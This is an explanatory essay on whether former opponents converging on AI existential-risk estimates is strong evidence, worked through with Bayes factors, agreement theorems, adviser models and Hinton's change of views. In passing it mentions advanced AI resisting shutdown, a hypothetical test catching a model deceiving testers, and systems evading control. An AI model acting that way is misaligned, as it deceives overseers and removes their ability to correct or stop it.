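# Agreement from opposite starting points as evidence about AI risk

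## What is the claim about people who come to agree from opposite sides?

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Specialists disagree widely about the size of this risk, including the few whose research made current systems possible. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data. For years all three were publicly optimistic about what they had built. They split in 2023, when VentureBeat reported that Hinton and Bengio were highly concerned about catastrophe, while LeCun thought that those raising the alarm were exaggerating.

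The three laureates remain split. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Bengio had warned Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were on the horizon. A few weeks after Hinton's interview, Forlini (2026) published *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. So two of the three changed their minds and LeCun did not. What should somebody who cannot judge the technical questions make of that?

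People use opinions as evidence about AI risk because an AI catastrophe has not happened and could happen only once, so nobody can count how often it occurs. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on a large survey of AI researchers, cautions that the respondents' percentages are expert guesses about an unprecedented risk, not measured frequencies. Much of the case for concern also rests on conceptual arguments about how future AI would behave, which present experiments cannot settle. One example is the argument that a sufficiently advanced system would resist being switched off whatever its goal, because a machine that is off cannot pursue any goal. Tests on today's systems are relevant to this argument, but the systems it describes do not exist yet.

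That leaves the judgment of people who have studied the arguments. In a September 2026 article, published in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg's journalists answered the question of whether AI will kill everyone with "nobody knows", then turned to surveys of experts and practised forecasters as the best attempt at an answer they knew of. An expert's verdict gives people who cannot check an argument themselves some indirect evidence of how good it is. That evidence is harder to use when the verdicts conflict. The commentator Richard Hanania observes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there is none on this subject.

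How people came to their opinions about AI risk matters as well as how many hold them. In its strongest form, the thesis is that agreement between former opponents is better evidence than the same agreement among people who always thought alike. Someone who was inclined to fear AI from the start needs little argument to go on fearing it, while someone who publicly dismissed the fear, with their reputation at stake, presumably needed a lot to change their mind. If people who once expected disaster have also become calmer, so that both groups end up near the same estimate, the agreement is hard to attribute to either group's temperament or social circle.

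The main doubt is that people change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with truth, such as a new job, new friends, growing older, enjoying attention or getting caught up in a mood. LeCun explains part of the present alarm in this way. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said in Paris in September 2026 that its proponents were partly wrapping themselves in an ethical cloak, and he spoke of an enormous superiority complex. The public mood also swings. By Bloomberg's account, people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until a run of incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 brought them back. An incident can be a good reason to change one's mind, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone has learned something from the news or only been frightened by it.

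### Priors, odds and Bayes factors

Some vocabulary from probability theory makes both the thesis and the doubt more exact. Suppose a woman thinks, before looking, that there is a 20% chance her neighbour is at home. This is her *prior*, the probability she gives a claim before taking in some evidence. It is often easier to work with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

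She then looks out and sees that his kitchen light is on. She knows that he has it on nine evenings in ten when he is at home, and that a timer switches it on three evenings in ten when he is away. The light is therefore 0.9/0.3 = 3 times likelier if he is at home than if he is not. That number is the *Bayes factor*, and the rule for using it is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

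Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so hers is now 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. This is her *posterior*, the probability she gives the claim after considering the evidence.

The Bayes factor depends as much on how often the light is on when the neighbour is away as on how often it is on when he is at home. If the timer ran nine evenings in ten, the factor would be 1 and she would have learned nothing by looking. Similarly, if respected sceptics would join the worried side nearly as often in a world where the danger was imaginary, then the news that one has done so has a Bayes factor close to 1, however dramatic the story. Defenders of the thesis have to maintain that such conversions would be much rarer in that world. They hope that a person who moves from 20% to 43% has in effect reported a Bayes factor of 3.

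A second person's agreement adds no evidence if it rests on the same information as the first person's view. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides an almost pure example. Kauk put a standard survey question about extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts produce. Kauk does not treat these as 241 separate judgments, since the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts.

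### Changes of side, convergence and old agreement

People who speak of growing agreement about AI may mean quite different things. A *change of side* is a documented move from rejecting a stated claim to accepting it, or the reverse. Whether someone has changed sides therefore depends on which claim is stated. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom), his own probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The remark appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the website of the campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hendrycks changed sides on the claim that catastrophe is more likely than not, but probably not on the claim that the risk is worth taking seriously, because 20% is already a large risk.

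*Convergence* is a narrowing of the gap between people's positions, whether or not anyone changes side. Someone who falls from 90% to 70% and someone who rises from 5% to 20% have converged, though they still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. The gap can also widen when people reason correctly and read the evidence in the same way. Suppose two observers of the neighbour's window start at 1% and 20%, and both apply a Bayes factor of 3. They end at about 3% and 43%, so the gap grows from 19 percentage points to 40 without either being stubborn. The ratio between their odds stays at about 25 to 1. If that ratio does shrink, they must have learned different things or read the same thing differently.

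Agreement that existed from the start is a different kind of evidence. Before anyone had spoken at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5%, far above AI researchers' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the audience's self-selection first among the likely reasons, so much of what an outsider can learn from such a figure is about who chose to attend.

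### Three claims inside "AI risk"

"AI risk" covers at least three claims, and all this assumes that people are agreeing or disagreeing about the same one. The *timeline claim* is that AI far more capable than humans will arrive soon. The *danger claim* is that such AI, if built by foreseeable methods, would probably escape human control or act against human interests. The *policy claim* is that the risk justifies slowing, regulating or otherwise changing AI development.

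LeCun rejects all three claims on separate grounds. He disputed the timeline claim in Paris, telling his audience that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, are not a viable route to humanlike intelligence. In Seoul a month later, he called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI advances gradually in many fields and that no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he opposed slowing development on the same occasion. If he came to believe that language models were enough, his reasons for rejecting the other two claims would mostly still hold.

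Other researchers mix the claims more freely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience of machine learning. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (for Field, AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These shares add up to 119%, so if nearly everyone answered both items, roughly a fifth of the respondents or more must have agreed with both. They divided almost evenly on the danger itself, with 51% expecting drives towards self-preservation to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Field also found that the answers fell into two clusters, corresponding to views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable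 agent. The sample is small and only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the percentages are rough. But the clusters suggest that a change of mind can be hard to interpret, because a person persuaded of one claim may also adopt related claims without having met a separate argument for them.

People who agree about the danger also do not always agree about policy. In the survey that Portfolio describes, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power, but only 34% said a slower global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Another 34% chose a faster pace. People can also support the policy claim for other reasons. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most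 powerful models and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The danger the researchers named most often for the next ten years was malicious use by humans, which is not part of the danger claim.

Two people can give the same p(doom) while disagreeing widely about the estimates behind it. In an invented example, Ruth and Omar both think that only AI far more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe. Each calculates p(doom) as the chance that such AI arrives by 2050 times the chance that it proves catastrophic if it does. Ruth starts out worried, with 80% for arrival and 50% for catastrophe given arrival, or 40% overall. Omar starts out dismissive, with 8% and 12.5%, or 1% overall. Some years later, Ruth has decided that progress is stalling and cuts her chance of arrival to 20%, while Omar has been impressed by new systems and raises his to 80%. With their other estimates unchanged,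 both now put p(doom) at 10%.

Ruth and Omar now agree on the overall risk, but they still disagree about both claims behind it. Neither has moved on the danger claim, where Ruth's figure is still four times Omar's. On the timeline claim, they have moved past each other and now disagree in the opposite direction. To an onlooker they would seem to have met in the middle, but if the AI does arrive, Ruth will put the risk at 50% and Omar at 12.5%.

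Two people who give the same p(doom) could also want very different policies. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to single p(doom) figures because one person may give a high figure believing that the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another believing that it can but won't.

### What experts currently estimate

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its newest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of experts, collected between May and June 2026. The Cybernews poll is more recent, though small and run by a news outlet.

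| Respondents | What they estimated | Time limit | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
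| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI directly causing the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over four in ten gave at least 10% | Alliancy |

The answers vary very widely around the medians. Hanania notes that in the December 2024 round, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of five experts, three of whom said no.

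The AI Impacts median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the later figure may reflect different people as well as changed opinions, because AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading venues. The doubling therefore can't establish that the profession changed its mind. About 10% of those invited to the latest round replied, and the survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less at those venues than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the extinction question in 2023, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

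Wording affects the answers to some survey questions much more than others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents were randomly given different versions of the extinction question, including one limited to the next hundred years, and that the median answer to every version was 5% or 10% in 2023. The effect on timelines was much larger. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098.

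Statements by individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gathers several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave extinction more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some way over the same period. Hinton has said "more than 50 percent" for an existential threat, 10–20% for extinction within three decades, and about 10% for extinction within one. Read without their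 wording, Hinton's numbers could suggest that he changed his mind, when he may only have been answering different questions.

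## Why might agreement from opposite starting points carry more evidence?

Someone who states a probability both before and after studying a question also reveals how strong they found the evidence. Posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, so an observer who knows both sets of odds can divide one by the other:

Bayes factor = posterior odds / prior odds

Suppose a sceptic's probability for the danger claim rises from 1% to 20%. Their odds have risen from 1/99 to 1/4, a Bayes factor of 24.75, so they judged the evidence about 25 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. An observer who trusts that judgement, and has not yet seen the evidence, can multiply their own prior odds by the same factor without adopting the sceptic's prior. If the observer started at 5%, or odds of 1/19, they would go to about 57%, well above the sceptic's 20%.

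| Change of mind | Odds before | Odds after | Implied Bayes factor | Where it takes an observer who started at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 0.0101 | 0.25 | 24.75 | 57% |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 11% |
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 90%, unchanged | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5% |
| 80% to 20% | 4 | 0.25 | 1/16 | 0.3% |

The person at 90% is the most alarmed in the table, but their factor of 1 gives the observer no reason to update. This is the best argument for valuing changes of mind above long-held agreement. That person could still be right and well informed. They may have reached 90% years ago on excellent evidence, and dividing by the prior removes that evidence along with any natural pessimism. An observer who hasn't seen that evidence should still ask for it.

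The same arithmetic explains why a large change of mind should be rare when the claim is false. Seeing the neighbour's kitchen light had a Bayes factor of 3, while a dark window would have had one of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. When he is away, the light is on three evenings in ten, so the average factor is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. The average is always 1 when the claim is false (or less, if some evidence could appear only when the claim is true), so large misleading factors must be rare. A factor of 24.75 or more can occur in at most one such case in 24.75, or about 4%. This limit applies only to people who read their evidence correctly, and it doesn't cover changes of mind that have nothing to do with evidence.

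### Knowing where someone started

The calculation is very sensitive to a low starting probability. Moving to 20% from 10%, rather than from 1%, multiplies a sceptic's odds by only 2.25, while moving to 20% from 0.1% multiplies them by about 250. Someone who used to call the danger "negligible" could have meant any of these starting points, but not exactly zero, because multiplying odds of zero by any finite factor still gives zero.

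Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, build a model around this problem. Each person in it has a *perspective*, which is their prior expectation about some unknown quantity, and receives a private signal about that quantity. Their opinion is a weighted average of the two:

opinion = (perspective + expertise × signal) / (1 + expertise)

Expertise here means the precision of the signal. If someone's expertise is 1, their opinion lies halfway between their perspective and their signal. An opinion of 3 therefore implies a signal of 7 if their perspective is −1, but a signal of only 4 if their perspective is 2. An observer who doesn't know the perspective can't tell which signal the person received.

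Observers in the model choose whose opinion to look at, and they want the one that leaves them with the least noise. The noise has two parts:

noise = 1/expertise + 1/(expertise² × how precisely the observer knows the perspective)

Suppose one expert has expertise 2, but the observer knows their perspective only vaguely, with precision 0.25, so the noise is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A second expert has expertise 1, but the observer knows their perspective well, with precision 10, so the noise is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The observer learns more from the second expert, despite their lesser expertise. Sethi and Yildiz describe this as a trade-off between well-informed and well-understood sources.

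In this model, the distance between a source's perspective and the observer's own doesn't affect the choice of source. A long-standing ally whose prior is equally well documented would be as useful as an opponent. A public sceptic may still be unusually useful because they wrote down what they thought before changing their mind.

In the model, listening to one's own side can also be rational. Observing someone's opinion teaches the observer about that person's perspective, which makes the same person more attractive to consult next time. Rational people who start out knowing one another's perspectives moderately well can therefore split into groups whose members observe only each other. If they start out knowing those perspectives better than a certain threshold, everyone eventually consults whoever is best informed.

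Sethi and Yildiz assume that the quantities being estimated are normally distributed, that people state their opinions honestly, and that everyone's level of expertise on each question is publicly known. The last assumption is the hardest to apply to AI risk, because people disagree about whether building neural networks makes anyone an expert on what far more capable systems would do. They also assume that perspectives are only differences in outlook, so nobody learns anything about the world from another person's prior.

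### A sceptic and a worried person meet at 20%

Suppose the sceptic rises from 1% to 20% and a worried person falls from 80% to 20%. They now agree exactly, but the worried person's odds fell from 4 to 1/4, a Bayes factor of 1/16. The worried person therefore found evidence against the danger claim nearly as strong as the sceptic's evidence for it.

The observer can multiply the factors if the two bodies of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one person saw doesn't help us predict what the other saw. The product is 24.75 × 1/16, or about 1.55, which raises the observer's probability from 5% to about 7.5%. The sceptic alone would have raised it to 57%.

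Two sceptics would have been far more persuasive. If both rose from 1% to 20% on independent evidence, their factors would multiply to about 613, moving the observer from 5% to 97%. Their agreement would carry about 400 times as much evidence for the claim as the mixed pair's, even though both pairs end at 20% and the sceptics started on the same side.

For the mixed pair, the effect on the observer depends heavily on where the two meet. If both had ended at 50%, the combined factor would have been 24.75, enough to raise the observer's estimate to 57%. If both had ended at 5%, the factor would have been about 1/15, and the estimate would have dropped to 0.4%. At about 16.7%, the two changes cancel exactly. The same two former opponents agree completely in all three cases, so an observer who hears only that opponents now agree doesn't know which way to move.

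When a sceptic and a worried person converge, it is less likely that both were following a fashion. A wave of public fear could raise many sceptics' estimates together, and their factors would then overstate the evidence, but the same wave would not also lower the estimates of worried people. However, because the two people moved in opposite directions, their movements largely cancel each other as evidence.

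### When both saw the same evidence

Independence is hard to achieve because people who follow AI read many of the same papers and news reports. The observer should count a shared report only once, though a second person who interprets it the same way can provide some reassurance that the interpretation is sensible.

Agreement is harder to interpret when people reach it by moving in opposite directions. Suppose the sceptic and the worried person both changed their minds over a single report that testers had caught an advanced AI model deceiving them. The sceptic had thought that such systems would not deceive anyone. The worried person had expected deception that no tester could catch, and was relieved. Both can have followed the rule for updating correctly, and they now agree on a number, but they still disagree widely about what the report means. Each compares how likely the report was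 if the danger is real with how likely it was if not, and their ratios differ by a factor of 24.75 × 16 = 396.

Multiplying their factors to get 1.55 would be a mistake, because there is only one piece of evidence and at least one of the readings must be wrong. An observer with no idea whose reading is better might give each a 50% chance of being right and average their probabilities. The observer needs the probabilities themselves because different pairs can produce the same factor. Suppose the sceptic gave the report a 49.5% chance of appearing if the danger claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false, while the worried person gave it 5% and 80%. The averages are 27.25% and 41%, for a Bayes factor of 0.66, which lowers the observer's probability for the danger claim from 5% to 3.4%. If the sceptic's figures had been 99% and 4%, the sceptic's factor would still have been 24.75, but the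 averages would have been 52% and 42%, for a factor of 1.24, and the observer's probability would have risen to 6.1%.

When people share the same evidence, their before-and-after figures may not even show whether an outsider's estimate should rise or fall. The outsider has to ask each of them why the report seemed more or less likely, and judge the answers.

### Can enough evidence make the starting point irrelevant?

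A second argument for the thesis does not require an outsider to work out what evidence anyone had. The outsider may worry that someone's conclusion about AI risk merely reflects their prior. If people with very different priors all reach the same conclusion, the priors seem not to matter any more, and the outsider no longer has to decide whose was right.

The mathematics behind this hope comes from a theorem on the merging of opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the theorem concerns two people who have different priors, P and Q, about a process and watch the same stream of data indefinitely. The main condition is *absolute continuity*, which means that any event with probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q. Then the person who holds Q can be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that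 the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both people can be certain.

One person expects a bent coin to land heads almost every time and another expects almost no heads, but neither rules out any possibility. After seeing 2,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, both will put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 20%. This is the most convincing kind of agreement from opposite starting points, and it comes from the long record of tosses they both saw.

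The sceptic who started at 1% and the worried person who started at 80% can't both have reached 20% by reading the same evidence in the same way. They are estimating whether a single claim is true, so evidence they read alike multiplies both their odds by the same factor. Evidence strong enough to move the sceptic from 1% to 20% would have moved the worried person from 80% to 99%. Shared evidence in favour of the claim would need a factor of about 10,000 to bring them within one percentage point of each other, and both would then be at 99% or above. On a yes-or-no question, evidence that overwhelms the priors leaves people close to certainty, so it can't explain why former opponents meet at 10% or 20%.

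Two people who disagree can both expect new evidence to bring them to agreement, but on different conclusions. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* considers two people with different priors who await an experiment. If the experiment will reveal the truth completely, both expect it to end their disagreement. But the sceptic, who puts the probability of danger at 1%, thinks there is a 99% chance that the result will bring the worried person down to zero. The worried person, who puts it at 80%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will make the sceptic certain of the danger.

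All this assumes that people know how to interpret the data. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask what happens if people are slightly unsure. In their simplest example, two people want to know whether the world is in state A or state B, and both watch the same endless sequence of signals, each an *a* or a *b*. In the standard version, both know, say, that *a* makes up 70% of signals in state A and 30% in state B. As they see more signals, the frequency of *a* shows them which state they are in, so they eventually agree.

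Now suppose the first person is almost sure that the frequency of *a* in state A is within half a percentage point of 70%, and the second is almost sure that it is within half a point of 72%. (For state B, they expect figures close to 30% and 28%.) Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are worthless. If the frequency settles at 70%, the first person becomes nearly certain of state A. The second expected a figure closer to 72%, so they conclude that the signals are worthless and return to their prior. If their priors for state A are 1/3 and 2/3, their final probabilities will differ by at least 1/3 whatever the frequency turns out to be. Beforehand, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

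Acemoglu and colleagues defend the general idea behind discarding a long record that is two points off. In their example, a country is suspected of having a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere would make inspectors suspect that their instruments were faulty or that the local geology was responsible. Similarly, a long run of reports that AI models misbehave in tests could persuade one reader that the models are dangerous and another that the tests are badly designed.

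Their main theorem shows that for every standard model, some vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about the signals is enough to produce lasting disagreement. But the kind of uncertainty matters: in one family of examples, agreement fails if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. Nobody can measure which kind of distribution better describes experts' uncertainty about AI evidence, so the result shows only that agreement may fail.

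In the same paper's models, people come to agree about future signals, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, while still disagreeing about the underlying state of the world. By analogy, two researchers could come to predict every test result on current AI systems equally well and still differ over whether a far more capable system would escape control. The models also show that when the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs come arbitrarily close during a long middle period before drifting apart again. An outsider who finds former opponents in agreement may be observing them during that period.

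Persistent disagreement is therefore poor evidence of stubbornness. The political scientist John Bullock argues that learning need not bring the views of ideal Bayesian reasoners closer together, and that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. Likewise, LeCun's continued disagreement with Hinton and Bengio does not by itself show that anyone has refused to consider the evidence.

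#### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem can seem to avoid these difficulties. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) summarises it, if rational people have identical priors and their posteriors are common knowledge, then their posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if they had different evidence and never describe it to each other.

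The theorem assumes a common prior, so it does not apply to people who differ about AI because they began with different priors. Bostrom and colleagues call that assumption problematic, and note that it is also hard to make everybody's honest probabilities common knowledge.

It applies better if their apparent starting points were already posteriors. Suppose two people began at 5%, and different evidence then took one to 1% and the other to 80%. The evidence multiplied the first person's odds by about 0.19 and the second's by 76. If the evidence is independent, each can work out the other's factor from the other's estimate, and both should settle at about 43%. Their agreement would then reflect everything either had learned. This is the ideal case for outsiders, but it depends on a shared prior, which people on opposite sides of the AI debate may never have had.

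### Advisers with known biases

People also trust agreement between opponents because each side has an interest in denying what the other says. If the seller's surveyor and the buyer's surveyor both value a house at £300,000, the figure is more believable than if the seller had hired both. This has little to do with priors, since both surveyors may have expected the same value before seeing the house. A *bias* in this sense is an interest in what the listener does. It can distort an adviser's report even if their private opinion is sound, whereas a prior affects the opinion itself.

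Someone can change their mind without speaking against their interest, or the reverse. An executive at an AI company who has always rated the danger at 50% has not changed their mind, so their recent history implies a Bayes factor of 1. But if the company loses money when people are frightened, a public warning from that executive runs against their interest and may deserve attention for that reason. An unpaid sceptic who goes from 1% to 20% has no such interest to overcome, but their change of mind is informative.

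*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) argues that a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice may do best to consult a biased source. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains this idea by noting that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

Suppose a minister thinks the danger claim has a 5% chance of being true and will act only if that probability passes 50%. A neutral adviser would warn her in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 20% where it is false, so a warning has a Bayes factor of 4 and raises her probability to 17%. Nothing this adviser says can change her decision. A second adviser, who dislikes raising alarms, would warn her in 30% of cases where the claim is true and 1% where it is false. A warning from this adviser has a Bayes factor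 of 30 and raises her probability to 61%, so she acts. Reassurance from the second adviser is very weak evidence, because it was likely either way, and lowers her probability only to 3.6%.

In this example, the adviser and the minister both lean towards doing nothing. Likewise, according to Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, a policy maker in Calvert's model who wants information should consult an adviser whose predisposition is close to her own. If that is right, listeners learn most from a change of mind on their own side. A reader inclined to dismiss AI risk has more to learn from a fellow sceptic who warns about it, and a worried reader has more to learn from another worried person who says that things look better.

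Letterie and Swank treat the adviser as a player in a game who chooses words for their effect, which Calvert does not. In their model, a policy maker favours a project by an amount *p*, and the project's unknown net benefit is equally likely to be any value from −*t* to *t*. An adviser who knows the benefit, and has a leaning of their own, says only whether to go ahead. If *t* is 10 and *p* is 4, the policy maker wants the project unless its benefit is below −4. An adviser with the same leaning says no exactly when the benefit is below −4, which is what the policy maker needs to know.

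An adviser who leans against the project by 3 says no whenever the benefit is below 3. When this adviser says no, the benefit could be anywhere from −10 to 3, with an average of −3.5, and the policy maker still expects to gain 0.5 by going ahead. She ignores the advice because this adviser would have objected to most projects. A warning from someone who warns about nearly everything is weak evidence for the same reason.

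The adviser a policy maker learns most from may not be the best at persuading others. Letterie and Swank find that when the project also needs parliament's approval, a policy maker facing a sufficiently hostile parliament has a reason to choose an adviser closer to parliament's median member. A campaign that wants to move sceptics has the same reason to put forward a former sceptic, so listeners have reason to consider who chose the speaker. Experiments can test whether audiences do trust converts more.

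Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth perfectly and care about her decision, and she knows which way each is biased. Consulting both rather than just one never helps her if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. A single round of advice never reveals everything they know, but a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may.

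This is the clearest formal support for preferring opposed sources, but it doesn't cover anyone changing their mind. The experts in the model know the answer from the start, and consulting both helps because each has a motive to expose the other's distortions. On AI risk nobody knows the answer, so both experts may be honestly wrong in the same way, and a rebuttal can reveal only what one of them knows.

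Which conclusion serves a person's interests is also less clear than the model requires. An AI company employee may want to calm regulators, or may want investors to believe that the product is very powerful. LeCun accuses those raising the alarm of vanity, and others could point out that he has a reputation as an optimist to protect. If an observer can't say in advance which conclusion would suit a speaker, the speaker's interests can't make either conclusion more credible. A person who changes employer and opinion at the same time may also have acquired a new bias.

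### When a consensus indicates knowledge

Former opponents might agree because they have found the truth, or because they have a common enemy or have come to share a prejudice. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions that must all hold. The parties must use the same standards of evidence, formal methods and basic categories. Several different lines of evidence must seem to support the conclusion. And the people who agree must be socially diverse, which makes it harder to explain their agreement by a shared background or interest. Miller's later short book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, also discusses how to recognise such a consensus.

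Opposite starting points mainly add diversity, but only some. Hinton and a young safety researcher who once disagreed with him about AI risk may still have read the same papers and worked in the same few companies. Two people who always agreed could be more diverse in Miller's sense if they came from different countries, professions and political traditions.

Miller's requirement of shared standards is harder to meet for AI risk. Some people give great weight to conceptual arguments about future systems, while others want to see the behaviour in a real machine first. If a member of each group moves to 20%, one because of an argument and the other because of an experiment, each may regard the other's reason as worthless. If both reasons are sound, their agreement could still be a sign that different lines of evidence support the same conclusion. But an outsider can't tell from their agreement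 whether both reasons are sound, and has to examine the argument and the experiment separately.

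## Who moved from doubt to concern, and what changed their minds?

Many AI researchers used to set the danger aside because they thought it was far off. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's 2015 profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes several of them. Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines far smarter than people could escape human control. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told the magazine that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early. Bart Selman, who helped run a panel on the subject at an earlier meeting of AI researchers, recalled that people there found it interesting but didn't think it would happen. Oren Etzioni, who had mocked such fears as a "Frankenstein complex", granted that the field would have to face the questions one day and said that much of the disagreement was about time scale.

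Someone who thought powerful AI would be dangerous but doubted it was close can become alarmed just by coming to think it is close. So it matters which claim each convert used to reject. The best evidence is what they said at the time, since people describing their own conversion can easily exaggerate how much their views changed.

### Geoffrey Hinton

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He left partly so that he could speak freely about the risks, though Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that he also gave his age, 75, as a reason. Most of the coverage presented him as an optimist who had turned against his own work.

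Hinton had already been gloomy eight years earlier. The New Yorker's profile describes a meeting at the Royal Society where Bostrom complained that people either thought controlling such AI was probably hopeless or thought the problem would solve itself. Later that day Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people, which is a fear of misuse rather than the danger claim.

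The reporter then asked him whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". The one exception he offered was a baby and its mother, where biology gives the baby control. He made nearly the same remark in May 2023, when he explained his lack of optimism by saying that he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones (The Decoder, 2023). Before 2023, Hinton had not rejected the danger claim, and he seems to have been inclined to accept it.

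Hinton's timeline shortened. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had expected AI to take up to 50 years to outsmart humans, but that he now tentatively estimated 5 to 20 years. The earlier estimate fits the date of 2070 he gave Bostrom.

Hinton's behaviour also changed, more than his beliefs about danger did. When Bostrom asked him in 2015 why he was doing the research, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was apparently willing to accept the risk while he thought it lay beyond 2070. By the autumn of 2026 he was telling Channel 4 News that the race should slow down before AI systems begin building their own successors without human help.

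#### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton had long thought of artificial neural networks as a poor imitation of the brain. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he now suspected digital systems had a better way of learning. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet he said GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

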